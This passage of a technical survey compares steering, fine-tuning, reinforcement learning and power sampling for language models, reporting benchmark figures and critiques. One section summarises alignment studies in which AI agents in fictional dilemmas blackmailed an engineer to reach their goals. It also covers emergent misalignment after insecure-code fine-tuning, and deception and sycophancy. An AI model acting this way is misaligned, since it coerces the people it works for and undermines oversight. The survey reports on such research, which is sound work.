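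| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weight adapters, all layers | 74.8 | 94.4 | 70.6 | 79.9 |
| First-order steering, one layer | 19.8 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| Best rival steering method (Linear-AcT), one layer | 1.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 30.3 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 2.1 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 27.4 |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from steering at a single layer, so the gap does not measure the approximation error alone. First-order steering's lead over other steering methods came mostly from one model. It averaged 64.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, against 25.4 for the best rival, but led by only 3.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B. Translating from weights to a vector hurt analogies most. A long analogy may be harder to produce with one averaged direction because it needs different words at every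 step.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) steered base models to try to reproduce what the corresponding reasoning models had learned. They compared reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with those trained by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

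Venhoff and colleagues first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, which correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens where the two models disagreed. A small network set the steering strength.

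To answer a new question, the hybrid runs both models on the same text. If the models agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's hidden state to select a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model before writing the token. The base model therefore writes the answer, while the reasoning model determines when to steer it. Because running the hybrid requires the reasoning model, it is useful for studying training rather than for replacing that model.

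Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model the hybrid closed on GSM8K, MATH500 and a third set of competition problems. It closed an average of 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. For the four distilled models, the paper reports 11 per cent, but that figure matches only the results on GSM8K and MATH500, and the average over all three tests is about 8 per cent. For QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, the hybrid closed 20 per cent of the gap.

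Three of the reasoning models share Qwen2.5-32B as their base, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in per cent.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

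Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs suggest that both the vectors and the timing matter. The full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and using random vectors made the models perform worse than the base models. Steering at random positions eliminated the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and reduced recovery to 28 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

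Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, whereas distillation also adds new ones from the teacher. This fits their training data, since reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs and distillation uses the teacher's. Among distilled models, recovery rose with size, from about zero for the two smallest to about 20 per cent for the largest, perhaps because larger base models already have more of the teacher's operations.

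The low recovery could also reflect the limits of steering, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The hybrids built from distilled models steered 12 to 24 per cent of tokens, about twice the share for the reinforcement-learning models. A dozen vectors might not capture so many changes, even if the base model were capable of each one. A high recovery is stronger evidence than a low one because it shows that the base model can produce the better answers with light steering at the right tokens.

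### How widely the new behaviour spreads

A demonstration shows what to do in one context but not in others. A coin model trained to write heads after one prompt fits its training data equally well whether it writes heads after every prompt or only after that one.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested AI agents in fictional dilemmas where they could reach their goals by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22 per cent of cases on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

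They then generated the training responses with an added instruction about values and openness, and removed the instruction before training. These responses more often explained the ethical reasons for the choice. After training on them, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The model had written this text itself, so fine-tuning probably added little new knowledge. It led the model to show, without the instruction, the behaviour that the instruction had drawn out.

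Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on another data set, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the original test and better results on the audits. It used only 3 million tokens, compared with 30 to 85 million for the near-copies. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19 per cent.

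Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the training examples don't resemble the test. In one experiment, fine-tuning on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training when a situation is unlike its safety training. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

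*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests a related idea directly, using a prompt that gives the model another character, such as a playful mentor. A first round of training on 8,000 web texts brings the model's responses under that prompt closer to its default ones. A second round then trains a behaviour under the same prompt. The behaviour spread more widely to other contexts than it did without the first round, although the size of the effect varied between behaviours.

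Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to counter ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the search had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Because the search selected these methods for their performance, they are better evidence of what good training data can achieve than of what a typical data set does.

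Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier could prevent it.

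A behaviour taught by fine-tuning does not always last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless examples can erase it, though the improvements from Anthropic's documents survived further reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

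## Reinforcement learning compared with sampling from the base model

Fine-tuning on examples shows the model the desired responses, whereas reinforcement learning usually only scores the model's own attempts, which at the start of training are ordinary first drafts. Reinforcement learning therefore has the same difficulty as best-of-n with responses the model very rarely produces.

### A batch with no successes

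GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with positive weights and lowers the probability of those with negative weights. If every response fails, every reward equals the average and all the weights are zero. (Implementations add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards for that prompt then teach the model nothing, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out.

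In the coin-flip example, suppose only a run of 20 heads earns a reward. A batch of 64 sequences has about 6 chances in 100,000 of containing one, so training goes through about 16,400 batches on average before it makes its first update.

When a batch of 64 contains its first success, the successful sequence has a weight of 7.9 and each failure a weight of −0.13. If the model has one adjustable logit per position and a learning rate of 1, this single update makes the run about 1.8 times as likely, so the next success tends to come sooner. By the same calculation, a typical batch contains a success after roughly 38,000 batches, or 2.4 million sequences. That is similar to the 3.1 million draws best-of-n needs for a 95 per cent chance of finding the run once. However, the trained model keeps what it has learned, while best-of-n must search again for the next request.

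Partial credit makes the task far easier. If the reward is the number of heads, almost every batch contains better and worse sequences, and the model produces the full run half the time after about 50 batches, or 3,000 sequences. Training carries progress from one batch to the next, unlike best-of-64, which gained nothing from this reward on the full run.

Starting with easier tasks also works. A batch of 64 has an 87 per cent chance of containing a sequence that opens with five heads. Once the model reliably opens with five, it again has a one-in-32 chance of opening with ten, and two more stages lead to the full run.

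The choice of starting model matters for the same reason. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. In each batch, it skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since training began, which concentrates training on responses to which the model still assigns low probability. With OLMo-3 7B, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 samples by up to 17 percentage points on programming tests and 3 on mathematics. After GRPO, single-answer accuracy was up to 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

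### The dispute over pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at large k measures the share of problems the model can solve given many attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up or overtook them at large k. The pattern appeared across several training algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the base model's existing solutions easier to sample. Distillation had a different effect, since a teacher's text can contain solutions that the student would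 not have found. The steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues are consistent with this, as they recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning but little of the gain from distillation.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a detailed example of the pattern. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and sampled 256 answers to each test problem. The table gives pass@k in per cent, with GRPO results averaged over three training runs.

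| Test and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, base | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| Omni-MATH, GRPO | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| MATH500, base | 34.5 | 61.0 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH500, GRPO | 74.1 | 88.4 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

On Omni-MATH, the trained model led the base model by 15 points at k = 1, but this lead had disappeared by k = 256. All three runs finished slightly below the base model, though the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On MATH500, the base model narrowed the gap, but the trained model stayed ahead throughout.

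Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found the reversal more often. They trained three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested them on several benchmarks. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the model scored lower after GRPO than before it at both k = 16 and k = 32.

### Where the losses fall

The overall score can change little even when results on particular problems change a lot, so Zhou grouped 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. The losses were concentrated on problems that the base model solved between about 0.2 and 10 per cent of the time. On this group, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points.

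Zhou attributes this loss to the small groups of samples used in training. The training objective does not explain it, because the tilted distribution, which is the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, makes every correct answer more likely when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. But if the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so give no signal for that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and narrow the range of answers the model gives, so a rare solution can lose most of its probability before it is ever sampled in training.

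Zhou tested this account with a method that samples eight answers from the base model and applies ordinary GRPO only if at least one is correct. On the other problems, which are the ones at risk, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model. On Omni-MATH, this raised pass@1 to 29.0 per cent and pass@256 to 73.0 per cent, and turned the 39-point loss on rarely solved problems into a gain of about 2 points. Stopping ordinary GRPO after 300 of its 1,000 steps also helped. In a single run, pass@1 was already 25.0 per cent at that point and pass@256 was still 70.2 per cent.

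These results fit the explanation, though Zhou compared models only before and after training and did not track the rare solutions during it. The paper's counts of lost problems are also hard to reconcile. One table gives about 201 across all problems and another gives 654 among the rarely solved ones alone, so the size of the effect seems less certain than its direction.

### Training that raises pass@k

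Other experiments found gains at large k. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. The coin-flip example makes this plausible, because most of the training time there passes before successes become common. A short run can end before that point, and would then show improvements only on problems the model could already solve.

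The training algorithm matters too. Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which add random noise to the model's weights, score each altered copy and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Evolution strategies used the same right-or-wrong rewards as GRPO and no outside solutions. They improved average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 over the base model, after training on GSM8K and after training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on harder problems. GRPO improved pass@1 more. Learning from rewards therefore does not necessarily cause the narrowing, although a test that stops at 32 samples provides little evidence about very rare solutions.

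Cai and colleagues went further by also training the model on solutions from a teacher model. Their curriculum has three rounds. At the start of each round, they sample up to 256 answers per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. The teacher then writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model trains on those solutions before GRPO continues on problems in a selected range of difficulty. The table shows pass@256 in per cent, averaged over MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

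| Model | Base | Ordinary GRPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised the average by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Across all five models, 538 problems had no correct answer among the base model's 256 samples. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that their base models had solved.

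Ordinary GRPO changed average pass@256 only slightly, but Llama's score fell 15 points and Qwen3-8B's rose 14. The Qwen3-8B gain, which came without a teacher, is evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning cannot improve pass@256.

The curriculum is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions add outside information. The teacher provides very few solutions, so most of the improvement probably came from the GRPO training that followed. But Cai and colleagues compare only the base model, ordinary GRPO and the full curriculum, so their results do not show how much the solutions and the later training each contributed.

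The scores also raise doubts about the set-up. Qwen3-8B answered only 20.3 per cent of MATH500 problems correctly on the first try, whereas a separate study, discussed below, measured 73.6 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-4B. A short output limit or a strict answer format could explain the low scores, and some of the "newly solved" problems might then be ones where the model had learned to finish its answer properly. The paper also contains at least one clear error. Its main table lists a pass@1 of 63.9 per cent for the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, but the full results give that figure as pass@2 and put pass@1 at 46.1 per cent.

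### What pass@k can and cannot measure

At large k, some correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. The problem is much worse for multiple choice. Ba and colleagues saw GRPO fall below the base model at k = 16 on tests including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores worse at this k than random guessing, so a fall in the score may only mean that the model has become more consistent.

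Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would remove many lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Cai and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning when the measure takes the reasoning into account. Programming tests are also harder to pass by luck, because the code must produce the right output for several inputs.

Success within any finite number of samples, k, is also only a proxy for reach. If 256 independent samples all fail, the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it could be 1 per cent or one in a billion. A problem that moves from "unsolved" to "solved" at k = 256 may therefore have gone from a success rate of 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, which is useful but hardly a new ability. Similarly, a problem that training appears to lose may only have dropped from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

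A crossing at k = 256 matters in practice when the operator has a checker, because they can then draw 256 answers and keep a correct one. The problems that benefit are Zhou's protected problems. Without a checker, the operator has to pick an answer some other way, and the trained model's large advantage at k = 1 matters more.

The largest gap in this evidence is scale. The experiments whose numbers are reported here all used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short training, mostly on mathematics. Larger models can already sample more of the useful solutions before training, and longer training gives rare successes more time to appear. Both should favour reinforcement learning, so results from small models are a poor guide to the limits of what it can teach the largest ones.

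### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions easier to sample, a better sampler might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power α and renormalises:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Z(x).

When α is greater than one, probability shifts from unlikely responses to likely ones. The result is the tilted distribution with the base model's log-probability as the reward and λ = 1/(α − 1), so the method needs no reward model, checker or training data.

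Ordinary low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token choice separately, while the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose an answer can begin with token A or token B. A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and B leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, A has a 57 per cent chance under the power distribution, because it leads to the likeliest complete answer. It has a 31 per cent chance under low-temperature sampling, because B has the larger total probability. Karan and Du argue that taking complete answers into account helps with reasoning, where a likely token can lead only to poor continuations.

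Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, since it sums over every possible response. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that needs only ratios of probabilities. The sampler picks a random position in the current draft, keeps everything before it and has the base model write the rest again, usually at a low temperature. It accepts the new draft with probability

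min{1, [P(new)/P(old)]^α · q(old)/q(new)},

where q is the probability of writing the replaced part with the sampler's settings. The second ratio corrects for the fact that the sampler proposes some continuations more often than others. If the rewriting happened at normal temperature, the rule would reduce to [P(new)/P(old)]^(α−1). With α = 4, the sampler would then always accept a more probable draft and would accept one half as probable one time in eight.

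The method adds 192 tokens at a time and attempts ten revisions after each addition, to avoid starting from a poor full-length draft. Karan and Du estimate that this takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation on MATH500.

The method was compared with models that had been trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly with a single final answer. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

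| Base model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

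Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and science, and beat it on programming, which the GRPO models had not trained on. On MATH500, lowering the temperature accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the improvement, with almost no extra computation. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO in Karan and Du's experiments, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, reflects the training run more than the sampler, because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

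Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1. It was also higher than the base model's until the two converged at large k, as one would expect if power sampling finds the base model's solutions in fewer samples but adds no new ones.

MATH500 also makes it easier for sampling from the base model to match reinforcement learning. In Zhou's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B found a correct answer to 96 per cent of the benchmark's problems within 256 samples, so a good sampler could in principle score very highly using only solutions the base model already produces. Results on MATH500 cannot show how the two approaches compare on problems that the base model almost never solves.

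Power sampling can make a rare target even rarer. It has no effect on a fair coin, since all sequences are equally likely. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, α = 4 raises this to 84 per cent, and the probability of 20 heads in a row rises from about one in 27,000 to 2.7 per cent. A run of 20 tails, which already has a probability of about one in 90 million, becomes 50 million times less likely. Reinforcement learning with a reward for tails would make tails more likely once it had sampled a sequence that earned a reward.

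### Faster samplers

Several teams have made sampling from the power distribution faster. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) replaced the sequence of revisions with particle filtering. Their method runs 64 drafts at a temperature of 1/α and copies or drops each one according to how well it fits the power distribution. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5 per cent and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, while the original sampler scored 70.6 per cent and took 28 times as long. These times are elapsed times, and the 64 parallel drafts still take far more computation than one.

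Azizi and colleagues also report a 22-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval. That comparison looks doubtful. Their GRPO score of 56.1 per cent is the same as in Karan and Du's paper, but their score for the base model is 64.0 per cent, compared with 32.9 in Karan and Du's, which suggests that the two sets of tests differed.

Other variants still revise the draft but choose better places to cut it. Decisions such as which method of proof to use often come early, and a random cut seldom falls early enough to change them. In a 679-token answer, the average length on MATH500, only about 4 per cent of random cuts fall within the first 30 tokens. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead cut where the entropy of the next-token distribution jumps. In a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, they prove that the number of revisions needed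 then depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also revise near uncertain tokens in *Sample Where You Struggle*, but they skip any block in which the base model was confident throughout. They reached 75.8 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and in their tests the method ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original sampler on the same software. The method omits part of the correction in the acceptance rule, so it only approximates the power distribution.

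### Why power sampling works

The approximation may matter less than the theory suggests. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the practical samplers do not reach the power distribution. With a large α, the original sampler's random walk soon behaves like a search that accepts only more probable text. In Power-SMC, repeated copying left only six distinct beginnings among the final 64 drafts, and the probability of the outputs hardly changed with α.

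Talwar and colleagues tested a much cruder method. They ran 16 drafts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0 per cent, nearly the same as Power-SMC (70.6) and higher than low temperature alone (63.1). On GPQA, it scored 29.7 per cent, below both. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu report that their sampler beats ordinary best-of-n in most settings at a similar token budget, but that comparison does not include periodic copying.

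Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution to test whether it is a good target. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 41.0 per cent on GPQA. For Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuning did worse on MATH500 than Power-SMC. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short outputs when fine-tuned.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a short reply usually has a much higher probability than any one long solution. The short reply is rare in the base model's output only because there are so many long solutions. Raising every probability to the fourth power causes the collapse because it increases the short reply's advantage over each long solution so much that their number no longer makes up for it. The approximate samplers avoid this failure because they never get close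 enough to their target distribution. Instruction-tuned models seem to resist it because their training has made them more reliable at producing answers of a suitable length.

When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a weakly sharpened distribution (α = 1.5), pass@k on MATH500 rose at large k, whereas higher values of α lowered it. Weak sharpening removes some of the errors that random token choices introduce into long solutions, but still allows less common solutions.
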